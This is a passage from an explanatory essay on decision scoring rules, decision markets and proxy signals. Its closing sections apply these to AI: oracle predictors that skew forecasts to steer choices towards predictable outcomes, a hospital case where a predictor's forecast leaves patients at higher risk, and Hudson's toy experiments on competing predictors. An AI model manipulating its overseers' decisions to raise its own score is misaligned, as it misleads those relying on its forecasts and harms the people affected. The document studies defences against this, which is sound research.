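If the branch were certain to lose 2 million, the cost would be $60,000.

The table shows what an honest consultant receives if the firm pays $1,000 per point of Brier score, divided by the chance that the firm picks the project.

| Project | Chance | Pay after a $2 million loss | Pay after a $3 million profit | Pay after an $8 million profit | Contribution to expected pay |
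|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 98% | $20 | $633 | $224 | $380 |
| Product | 1% | $50,000 | −$50,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Branch | 1% | $35,500 | $15,500 | $45,500 | $345 |

Payments for the product and the branch are 100 times their normal size. The consultant's expected total payment is $1,225, with a standard deviation of about $6,100. Falsely calling the product a certain loss now costs the consultant an expected $500, whereas it cost nothing when the firm always took the best project.

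The firm can make bad draws rarer only by making the payments for them larger. If it chooses each of the other two projects with probability 0.1 percent, the expected loss falls to $750, but the payments when one of them is chosen are 1,000 times their normal size.

The firm has some choice about who bears the risk. Theorem 4.2 of Chen and colleagues describes all the rules of this kind. Each comes from a strictly convex function G of all the forecasts together, through the formula

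G(P) − G′(P)·P + G′(P)(a, ω) / R(a),

where P is the full set of forecasts. Only the last term needs the division. If G is the sum of all the squared probabilities, the payment is 2p_a(ω)/R(a) minus that sum. The consultant's expected pay is still $1,225, but they can never owe more than $3,000, while the firm may have to pay almost $200,000. Wang and Pfeiffer, in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), build a version in which participants trade assets. According to Wang (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Decision Markets Implementations*, specially designed contracts can reduce the principal's worst-case loss in such a market even when some actions have very small chances.

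Paying a risk-averse consultant in lottery tickets is less effective here, because the firm would have to scale a range of about 200 points down to a probability between 0 and 1. Lying about the product would then lower the consultant's chance of winning the prize by only a quarter of a percentage point.

The same division fixes the market for solar and wind energy, where the last trader gained 2/9 by correcting the solar forecast and lying about wind. With random choice, the honest correction earns an expected 2/9 whichever investment the company favours, and the lie about wind loses 0.32. This removes the incentive to lie for a trader who cares only about the current forecast's score, but someone who can trade again later may still want to mislead the others first.

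### Why every action must be possible

Strict properness in this sense requires honesty to be the predictor's only best report, whatever forecasts the principal finally acts on, as in a market where others may trade afterwards. By Theorem 4.1, a rule can meet this requirement only if every action always has a positive chance of being chosen.

The reason is the same as in the earlier example of two consultants who disagree only about the product. If some final forecast gives the product no chance, the same report must be best for both consultants, even though it cannot be honest for both.

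A single predictor knows that the firm will act on their own forecast, and this allows rare exceptions. Suppose each project can only succeed or fail, and the product's part of G is (p − 0.3)², where p is its reported chance of success. A consultant who reports exactly 30 percent stakes nothing on the product, so the firm doesn't need to see its result and can give it no chance of being chosen. A consultant who believes the chance of success is 40 percent would still report honestly, because they expect 0.01 points from an honest report and nothing from reporting 30 percent.

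By Theorem 4.4, the firm may rule out an action only after forecasts at which the part of G′ belonging to that action is zero. Because G is strictly convex, at most one forecast for the action meets this condition when the other forecasts are held fixed. Theorem 4.3 shows that such exceptions are rare, since every region of possible forecasts contains a smaller region in which every action has a positive chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that the exceptions are useful in practice, because the firm wants to rule out bad projects but can rule out only projects whose forecasts match a baseline.

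### Keeping the promise to randomise

The firm draws a project at random after it has read the forecasts. If it draws a branch that is certain to lose 2 million, breaking its commitment to follow the draw saves an expected 5.5 million, and it already has the information it wanted.

A consultant who foresees this will change their report. Suppose the firm announces a 1 percent chance for each of the other projects, but follows through only one time in ten when one of them is drawn. With the original beliefs about the branch, the consultant now expects 0.47 points from an honest report. They can expect 0.58 by making the factory and the branch each look worth 2.95 million, so that the product looks best. The consultant again has an incentive to recommend the most predictable project, because the firm divides by the announced chances instead of the actual ones.

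The firm therefore has to know the real chance of each choice. Chen and colleagues point out that it can set these chances after reading the forecasts, as long as they are all positive and the consultant trusts the firm to use them both to draw the choice and to divide the score. But if a board will vote on the project, the chance of each choice may be unknown. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the required weights exists.

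A promise to choose partly at random is easy to keep for some decisions, such as which studies to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published findings would replicate. They had committed to repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 of the remaining 17 at random. They multiplied payoffs by the inverse of each study's chance of being selected, which meant a factor of 8.5 for the random ones. Ten of the top 12 findings replicated, as did four of the bottom 12. The correlation between price and result was 0.505, which the team calls suggestive evidence. There was no comparison market without random draws, so the project shows that the scheme is workable but not how much the draws improved the forecasts.

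Repeating an extra study harms nobody, but other random choices can. Wang points out that it appears unethical for a doctor to give a patient the treatment that specialists expect to be worse, and considers the commitment to randomise a barrier to practical use. In one of Wang's simulations without random choice, three learning agents distorted their reports but the combined forecast was still accurate. A firm with a single consultant has no other reports to offset the distortion.

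Dividing the score also does not help when the predictor's stake in the decision is not part of the score. Lovén and colleagues study an AI agent that states its confidence in a proposed action and is rewarded for the task only if an overseer approves. They argue that the randomised repair cannot be used here, because the reward for approval is intrinsic to the agent and the overseer does not provide it.

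### Scoring against a signal instead of the outcome

A principal can strictly elicit the whole forecast of a signal that the advice cannot affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) uses such a signal as a proxy for the outcome. The payment then does not depend on which action the principal takes, so the principal can always take the best one.

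In their first mechanism, the principal already has a private signal about one of the actions. For each action, advisers forecast the chance that a signal about it would be favourable. The principal scores the forecasts against its own signal, then combines them with that signal to choose an action.

In their simulations, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An adviser who believes that the chance of success is p should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability

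q = (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p) = (1 + p)/3,

and the principal can recover p as 3q − 1. For example, a forecast of 53.3 percent means a 60 percent chance of success.

The principal's signal concerns only one action, so the principal can score only the forecast for that action. Advisers must believe that the signal could concern any of the actions, or they would have no reason to be honest about the rest. Our firm could run a small trial of one project, drawn at random, and seal the result before asking for advice. It would still choose at random which project to test, but not which one to carry out.

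In the second mechanism, a principal with no signal of its own gives one adviser a share of its reward in return for their signal, and the other advisers forecast that signal. The share gives this adviser a strict incentive to be truthful only if the signal might change the decision. The third mechanism collects signals from two peers and rewards them for agreeing. A correction based on earlier similar tasks penalises blind agreement. This mechanism doesn't require observing an outcome, which helps when results take years.

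Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the first mechanism with three learning agents and two actions. After about 5 million rounds, the principal chose as well as a statistical model that could see every signal. They have not tested the mechanism on people, and they simulated only binary outcomes and signals.

### What the proxy must satisfy

A proxy can reveal only the features of the outcome that affect it. Suppose a trial is favourable with probability 20 percent if the project would lose 2 million, 50 percent if it would earn 3 million, and 80 percent if it would earn 8 million. These probabilities rise linearly with profit, so the forecast of the trial reveals only the expected profit. To learn the full distribution over the three results, the firm needs a trial with at least three possible findings, whose probabilities differ enough between the results for the firm to calculate the distribution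 from the forecast.

The consultant and the firm must also agree on how reliable the proxy is. If the consultant thinks that the trial is favourable 90 percent of the time before a success and 50 percent of the time before a failure, and that success has a 30 percent chance, they will forecast a 62 percent chance of a favourable trial. A firm that assumes the rates used in the simulations, 2/3 and 1/3, will infer from this forecast that success has an 86 percent chance.

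The consultant's information and the trial's result should be related only because both depend on the project's prospects. If both also rely on the same flawed market report, the consultant can forecast the trial well without knowing much about the project, and the firm will count the same evidence twice. If the consultant sees the trial's result beforehand, they can earn a perfect score by repeating it, which tells the firm nothing new. Wang and Pfeiffer warn that their second and third mechanisms also fail if the person who supplies the signal colludes with those who forecast it.

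Even a sound proxy weakens the incentives. In the simulated case, an error of d in the chance of success shifts the forecast of the signal by only d/3, so the Brier penalty is one ninth of what it would be for a forecast of the outcome itself. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a remedy called surrogate scoring, which corrects the score for the signal's known error rates. With error rates of one third, the principal asks for p directly and pays

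2S(p, z) − S(p, 1 − z),

where z is 1 for a favourable signal and 0 otherwise. If the project would succeed, this averages (2/3)(2S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)) + (1/3)(2S(p, 0) − S(p, 1)) = S(p, 1), exactly the score for a success. The same holds for a failure. The correction restores the full penalty but makes the payments vary more.

Further conditions apply when the proxy is built from other people's reports. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains that scoring people against the average report may work if everyone considers the average a better estimate than their own. An expert who knows more than the crowd would be rewarded for predicting the crowd's mistakes. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that prediction markets that settle on their own reports elicit truthful reports only if the participants start from a common prior, meaning the same initial beliefs.

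### Using repeated outcomes

Boeken and colleagues propose another way to remove the reward for predictability, for principals who can observe the chosen action several times. Suppose a firm tries a sales plan in n shops. The consultant forecasts a success rate f, and the plan succeeds in a fraction s of the shops. The firm charges the consultant

(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term estimates how much of the squared error is due to chance, so an honest consultant expects a charge of zero whether or not the plan is predictable. A false forecast has a positive expected charge.

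The charge alone gives the consultant no reason to prefer a good plan. But if the firm subtracts it from a share, the resulting payment strictly elicits both the best plan and its success rate. Adding up similar charges for several outcomes elicits the full distribution. This does not contradict Theorem 3.1, which concerns payments based on a single outcome.

The method assumes that the shops are independent trials with a success rate the consultant believes they know. A consultant who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 40 or 80 percent expects a charge of 0.04 even if they honestly forecast 60 percent, so they again have a reason to favour a more familiar plan.

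### Keeping advice out of its own evaluation

Della Penna's July 2026 paper puts these devices into a common framework, settlement factorization. In this framework, advice may influence the decision, but each adviser's pay must depend on a label, such as an outcome, audit or proxy, that their own report does not directly influence. Ordinary scoring rules also require that the report not change the label's overall probabilities. A firm that always follows the advice and observes only the chosen project violates this second condition.

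Della Penna lists "interchangeable modules" for producing a suitable label: random choice, proxies, compensation for private stakes, forecasts that remain accurate once announced, and competition between predictors. They are interchangeable only in that the paper's later theorems apply to any device that rewards honesty. For instance, compensation removes a consultant's private reason to prefer the product, but it does not let the firm score forecasts for projects it never carries out.

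Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the harm from a leak. Let ε be the largest possible difference between the actual label's probabilities and those of a label free of the adviser's influence, and let L be the range of possible payments. The leak then reduces the advantage of honesty over lying by at most 2Lε, and Della Penna gives an example where the reduction is exactly 2Lε.

Suppose the firm pays $1,000 per Brier point for forecasts of its trial, so that payments span $2,000. If the trial's staff read the consultant's report and this changes the chance of a favourable finding by up to 5 percentage points, the loss can reach $200. Misstating the project's chance of success by 30 percentage points costs the consultant only $20, so even a small leak could make lying worthwhile. Paying ten times as much would multiply both amounts by ten, so the firm has to reduce the leak itself, for example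 by keeping the report from the staff.

### Comparing the devices

The first row of the table is the share-based rule that these devices extend.

| Device | What it strictly elicits | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares at rising prices | The best action and its expected utility | Part of the principal's utility | The principal can measure its utility |
| Random choice, with the score divided by the chance | The full forecast for every action | Some worse actions and rare, very large payments | The principal keeps its promise and knows the real chances |
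| The principal's own signal as a proxy | For every action, whatever the signal can distinguish | Obtaining the signal, and weaker incentives or more variable pay | The signal is secret, beyond the adviser's influence and of agreed reliability, and might concern any action |
| Another adviser's signal as a proxy | The same | A share for that adviser, or payments to two peers | The same, and the people supplying and forecasting the signal do not collude |
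| A share minus the estimated forecast error | The best action and its full forecast | Part of the principal's utility and at least two trials of the chosen action | The trials are independent and the predictor is sure of the probabilities |

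## Adding a second predictor, and the dispute over AI predictors

A single consultant who earns both a share of the profit and a bonus for accuracy has a reason to recommend whichever project is easiest to forecast. A firm that hires two consultants can give the profit share to one and the accuracy bonus to the other, or it can make the two compete. Either way, the firm can always choose the best project and learn its full outcome distribution.

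### One recommends and the other forecasts

Caspar Oesterheld suggested the simpler arrangement while discussing an early version of the competitive one.

1. The firm asks the first consultant which project to choose.
2. It tells the second consultant the answer and asks for a full forecast of that project's result.
3. It carries out the recommended project.
4. It pays the first consultant a share of the profit, and the second by a strictly proper scoring rule for forecasts.

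The first consultant's pay doesn't depend on the forecast, so a share gives them the same reason as before to name the best project. The second consultant gives a forecast only after the project is chosen. Like the rain forecaster, they cannot affect the event, so an honest forecast maximises their pay.

The second consultant does best by reporting their true probabilities even if they disagree with the first. Suppose the first recommends the factory, while the second thinks the factory's probabilities are 40, 40 and 20 percent, which makes it worth only 2 million, and privately prefers the product. If the firm pays $100,000 per point of Brier score, copying the first consultant's probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent would cost the second an expected $6,000.

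The firm has to carry out the recommended project even when the forecast is discouraging. If a discouraging forecast could make it switch to the product, the second consultant would again have some influence over which project is chosen, and a reason to steer the firm towards a predictable one. The order of the consultants matters for the same reason. Oesterheld points out that if the second consultant described every project before the first recommended one, the second would want to mislead the first. The second consultant can safely see the first's estimate and learn from it.

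The consultants also must not pool their pay. Suppose both hold the original beliefs, the first has a 1 percent share, and the second earns $100,000 per Brier point. Together they expect $35,000 + $38,000 = $73,000 from the factory and $30,000 + $50,000 = $80,000 from the product. If they split the proceeds, they act like one predictor with a share and an accuracy bonus, and recommend the product.

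### Paying each predictor for beating the other

Hudson instead has both predictors forecast the outcome of every action. The principal judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts and takes the action that looks best. Once it sees the outcome, it scores both forecasts for that action by the same strictly proper rule and rewards each predictor with its own score minus the other's. With more than two predictors, it subtracts the average of the others' scores.

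The subtraction removes the reward for predictability. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster's expected score is Σq² minus their squared error, where q is the true belief about the chosen action. The term Σq² is what made the product attractive to a single consultant. If two consultants, A and B, share the belief q, the term appears in both scores and cancels, so A expects

(B's squared error) − (A's squared error).

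If B is honest, B's error is zero for every project. A then gains nothing by steering the firm's choice, because A's expected score is at most zero whichever project the firm takes, and it is zero only if A's forecast for that project is accurate.

The table applies this to the factory and the product, at $100,000 per point. Both consultants believe the usual probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent for the factory, and 50, 0 and 50 percent for the product.

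| Reports | Firm takes | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | Factory | $0 | $0 |
| A calls the factory 50, 50, 0 | Factory | −$18,000 | $18,000 |
| A calls the product 40, 0, 60 | Product | −$2,000 | $2,000 |
| Both call the factory 50, 50, 0 | Product | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, A gives the factory a falsely poor forecast. A single consultant could tell this lie safely because the firm would then never build the factory. Here the firm follows B's more favorable forecast and builds it, and the result shows that A's forecast was wrong.

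In the last row, both consultants tell the same lie and the firm makes the wrong choice. This outcome is not stable if each consultant tries to maximize their own pay, because either one could correct the factory forecast, get the factory built and raise their expected pay to $18,000.

### Why every equilibrium leads to the best action

Hudson's Theorem 2 extends this to every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. In all of them, the principal takes its most preferred action, and every forecast for that action is honest.

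The proof uses the fact that the predictors' payments add up to zero. A predictor who is honest about every action has no error, so it expects a payment of at least zero whatever the principal does. In equilibrium, each predictor must then expect exactly zero, so any reports that let a predictor expect more than zero are not an equilibrium.

Suppose the more favourable of the two forecasts for the chosen action makes it look better than the best action really is. That forecast must be false. The other predictor can report the truth without changing the choice, because the principal is acting on the more favourable forecast. The truthful predictor then has no error while its rival has some, so its expected score is above zero.

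If no action looks better than the best one really is, but one predictor understates the best action, the other can describe that action truthfully. The principal then takes it, and the truthful predictor again expects more than zero. So the principal must be taking the best action, and a predictor who left any other error in the forecast for that action would gain by correcting the error.

It matters that the firm believes the more favourable forecast. If it went by the less favourable one and chose the product in a tie, both consultants could call the factory a certain loss, and neither could get it built by changing only their own report. The wrong choice would then be an equilibrium. Averaging the forecasts also works for two predictors if the principal maximises expected utility. With three or more, one honest predictor may be unable to outweigh the rest. In an earlier version of the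 paper, Hudson fixes this by occasionally leaving out one predictor at random.

### Forecasts for the actions not taken

The principal still does not score forecasts for rejected actions, but the rival limits how false those forecasts can be. Suppose A says the product is certain to make a loss. B can give it probabilities of 44, 0 and 56 percent, which make it look slightly better than the factory. The firm then launches the product, and B's slightly exaggerated forecast outscores A's far less accurate one by about $49,000 in expectation.

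The most accurate forecast that makes the product look as good as the factory is 45, 0 and 55 percent, with a squared error of 0.005. In equilibrium, neither consultant's squared error about the product can exceed 0.005, so each can shift only about 5 percentage points of probability from one result to another. For a branch that is certain to lose 2 million, the limit is 0.605. A consultant could claim that the branch has an even chance of earning 3 million, and the rival could not profit from the lie. The firm therefore gets close to the truth about a good fallback but learns much less about projects it would never consider.

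Hudson also gives a rule that strictly elicits every forecast. The principal takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Hudson acknowledges that this rule is fragile, because the slightest noise in the forecasts would make the principal choose among actions without regard to their value. A principal willing to choose partly at random has a more robust option. With competing predictors, it can randomize only among actions it would find acceptable, whereas with a single predictor it has to give every action some chance.

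Hudson's method avoids forecasting every action separately, which may be impractical when there are thousands. The principal splits the actions into two halves, asks the predictors what would happen if the search continued within each half, discards the worse half, and repeats the process on the other. The predictors can foresee where each search would end, so their forecasts for a half describe its best action. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 actions. The principal can also finish in one round by first asking a separate predictor which action the search would select, then comparing that action with all the others as a group.

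### When the predictors know different things

All of this assumes that the predictors have the same beliefs. Suppose B knows the factory well but knows nothing about the product, and gives each of the product's three possible results a one-third chance. A knows that the true probabilities are 50, 0 and 50 percent. If both are honest, the firm builds the factory and neither earns anything. If A exaggerates the product's prospects by reporting 44, 0 and 56 percent, the firm launches the product and loses an expected $500,000, while A expects to win almost $16,000 because B's forecast is so poor.

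A now wants the firm to choose the project that B understands least. The solar trader similarly wanted the company to take whichever investment the market had misjudged most. The division of labour avoids this problem because neither consultant's pay depends on what the other knows.

Different beliefs also cause problems when both consultants are honest. If their errors are independent, the more favourable of their forecasts will tend to be too favourable, and the firm will tend to choose projects that one of them has overrated.

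For AI predictors, one remedy is to have a model compete with a copy of itself, since copies have the same information. This works only if each copy treats the other's forecast as fixed. If a model instead treats the copy's forecast as always matching its own, its expected score is zero whatever it reports, so it has no incentive to be honest. Hudson spent much of the project looking for a rule that works when predictors have private information, and came to doubt that one exists.

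Competition has an advantage over the division of labour if the predictors might collude. Two consultants whose payments always add up to zero cannot take money from the firm by coordinating their reports, so if they pool their pay, they have no reason to prefer the product. But they also have no reason to be honest, and a small bribe from outside could sway them both.

### How far the uniqueness result reaches

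A symmetric scoring rule treats all outcomes, actions and predictors alike. Hudson also proves that if such a rule makes honesty optimal and leads to the best action for every complete and consistent ranking of outcome distributions, it must give each predictor a strictly proper score minus the average of the others' scores. The only term it can add is one that depends solely on the other predictors' forecasts.

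Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident in AI training, so developers would have to build in the competition deliberately. This follows for symmetric scoring, but the theorem does not cover the division of labour, which gives the two predictors different jobs and rewards one of them according to the principal's utility.

### Why AI researchers became interested

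Some researchers have proposed making advanced AI safer by building an "oracle", a system that only answers questions or makes forecasts and does not pursue goals in the world. Scoring rules are a natural way to train one. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the usual training loss for language models is the negative of the logarithmic scoring rule. But people act on forecasts, so a system that seeks accuracy could raise its score by changing what happens, as in the bank-run example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that maximises its long-term accuracy and so has a reason to make the world more predictable.

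Hudson illustrates the danger with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 percent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 percent without extra care and 20 percent with it. No forecast for these patients is accurate, because any forecast above 70 percent leads to care that lowers the risk to 20 percent, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90 percent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 percent, the closest the predictor can get to 90 percent without triggering the care, so the patient is left with the higher risk.

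The hospital can instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. Accurate forecasts are now possible, but having the hospital choose between the two options brings back the consultant's problem. The 90 percent risk without extra care has an expected Brier score of 0.82, while the 20 percent risk with it has only 0.68, so the predictor scores higher by claiming that extra care would raise the risk. A competing predictor with the same knowledge would report the true 20 percent, and the hospital would give the extra care.

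To estimate the size of such distortions when the forecast itself affects the event, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under 1,000 randomly generated patterns of influence. Of these simulations, 948 finished running. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about. The error averaged 0.100 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These are toy models with linear influence, so the results indicate only that the distortions can be more than negligible.

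Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. If there are two outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, the principal can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but that rule must penalize the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

A system could learn to influence outcomes even if its developers never reward it for doing so. Hudson's paper lists several ways this could happen. A model may search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers may keep the versions that proved most accurate in use. A model trained only on historical data may also keep pursuing accuracy in a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes.

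### The toy experiments

Hudson tested the competitive scheme on small neural networks in an artificial decision problem with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised network set the true outcome probabilities. A simulated principal with randomly generated utilities was more likely to choose actions that looked better according to the forecasts.

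Hudson trained the predictors with the logarithmic rule, and deliberately let the training adjust a forecast for its effect on the principal's choice as well as for its accuracy. This put the temptation to manipulate directly into the training signal. The first experiment compared three versions:

- a single predictor with no safeguard,
- a predictor competing with a frozen copy that made identical forecasts, and
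- a predictor competing with a variant of itself, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network, so that the two forecasts differed.

The unguarded predictor became the most accurate about the actions the principal took, because it steered the principal towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. Both kept rising under the two competitive versions, and the differences from the unguarded predictor were statistically significant.

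The second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson compared the two competitive versions with a simpler treatment that kept training from accounting for the forecast's effect on the choice. Competition with an identical copy did about as well as the simpler treatment, because identical forecasts earn identical scores for every action, so a predictor gains nothing by changing the choice and has only the incentive to be accurate. Competition between differing forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more fully than the simpler treatment, and gave the principal higher utility. Its advantage over competition with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

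The results held when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the Brier rule, added more predictors or pretrained the model on historical data. They are encouraging for training, but they test Theorem 2 only loosely. The theorem concerns a principal that always takes the action that looks best, while the principal in the main experiments had some chance of taking any action. The differing forecasts also came from one network with parts switched off, which is a milder form of disagreement than one between two advisers with separate sources.

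### Whether competition is worth the trouble

Hudson developed the early version of the scheme with Johannes Treutlein. Both had written the 2023 paper on self-influencing forecasts with Oesterheld, who asked what competition adds. The principal can simply divide the work between two predictors, whether or not they share the same beliefs.

Hudson's main answer was that the division of labour rewards one predictor according to the principal's utility, while competition rewards predictors only for accuracy. Stating what people value in a form that a machine can safely maximise is a central difficulty in AI alignment. Hudson argued that if developers could do this, they could train an AI to pursue those values directly and would not need forecasts.

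Oesterheld replied that decision scoring rules do not require anyone to write down a utility function in advance. The principal can ask for full forecasts, choose an action by its own judgement, wait for the result and then rate that one result. Competition spares the principal this rating, but it has to compare whole outcome distributions before acting. For a realistic decision, these would be enormous objects, and judging them seems harder than judging a single event that has already happened. (A predictor who doesn't know the principal's utility function even has a reason to be honest about nearly every action, as the sealed-envelope example showed.)

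Hudson thought it safer for a person to choose after reading the forecasts than to let a stated utility function in effect determine the choice. A maximiser pushes hard towards whatever the function rewards and may exploit anything it leaves out, while a person comparing forecasts doesn't exert that pressure. Oesterheld granted for the sake of argument that this is desirable, but said it doesn't favour competition between predictors, because a principal with a single predictor can also read the forecasts and choose for itself.

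Oesterheld also doubted that choosing between distributions is safer, because it could encourage predictors to find actions whose forecasts look good to a human reader, whether or not the actions are good. People make systematic mistakes about risk, and a large distribution gives predictors many ways to exploit them. Hudson accepted that the argument depends on people understanding the forecasts, which is a separate unsolved problem.

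Oesterheld seems right that nobody has to specify a utility function beforehand. Hudson's later paper makes the stronger objection that the outcome may change the principal's values or its ability to report them. Unlike a predictor rewarded only for accuracy, a predictor with a share gains from anything that raises the rating, including flattery or threats, just as the consultant gained from inflated sales figures. Attractive forecasts are also less of a worry under exact competition, because neither predictor gains by steering the choice if both have the same beliefs. But a principal that misreads honest forecasts can still choose badly.

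Which scheme is better may therefore depend on the decision. A firm can measure its profit, and its consultants probably know different things, so it would do better to divide the labour among them. Competition looks more suitable when the advisers are copies of one AI model and nobody would trust a rating made afterwards.

The two sides did agree on one difference, which is that competition also serves principals who do not maximise expected utility. For example, the variance-loving principal described earlier prefers a coin toss between 0 and 100 to a certain 100. No payment rule can give a single predictor a strict reason to recommend the toss. Two competing predictors need only describe all three actions honestly, and the principal then picks the toss. Oesterheld considered this difference real but not very important, because maximising expected utility seemed much more plausible than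 the alternatives.

### Predictors with no stake in the result

In later work, Boeken and colleagues list Hudson's competition as a notable solution but look for rules that work with a single predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid creating a predictor that seeks a high score.

They propose training on a fixed body of data, so that the effects of a forecast never feed back into the training. The data would record most sources as claims somebody made, not as facts, so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. The system would still forecast the consequences of its own answers, but its training would not favour any answer because of its consequences. A separate check would withhold any answer that the system considers too likely to cause harm.

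This resembles the simpler treatment in Hudson's second experiment, which also removed the reward for influencing the choice. Hudson's concern about historical data applies here too, since a model may learn to pursue accuracy in training and keep doing so once its forecasts have effects. Bengio and colleagues respond that, to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that nothing in training directly selects for them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

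The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but gives no finished method for doing so, so the argument depends on a system that somebody has to build.
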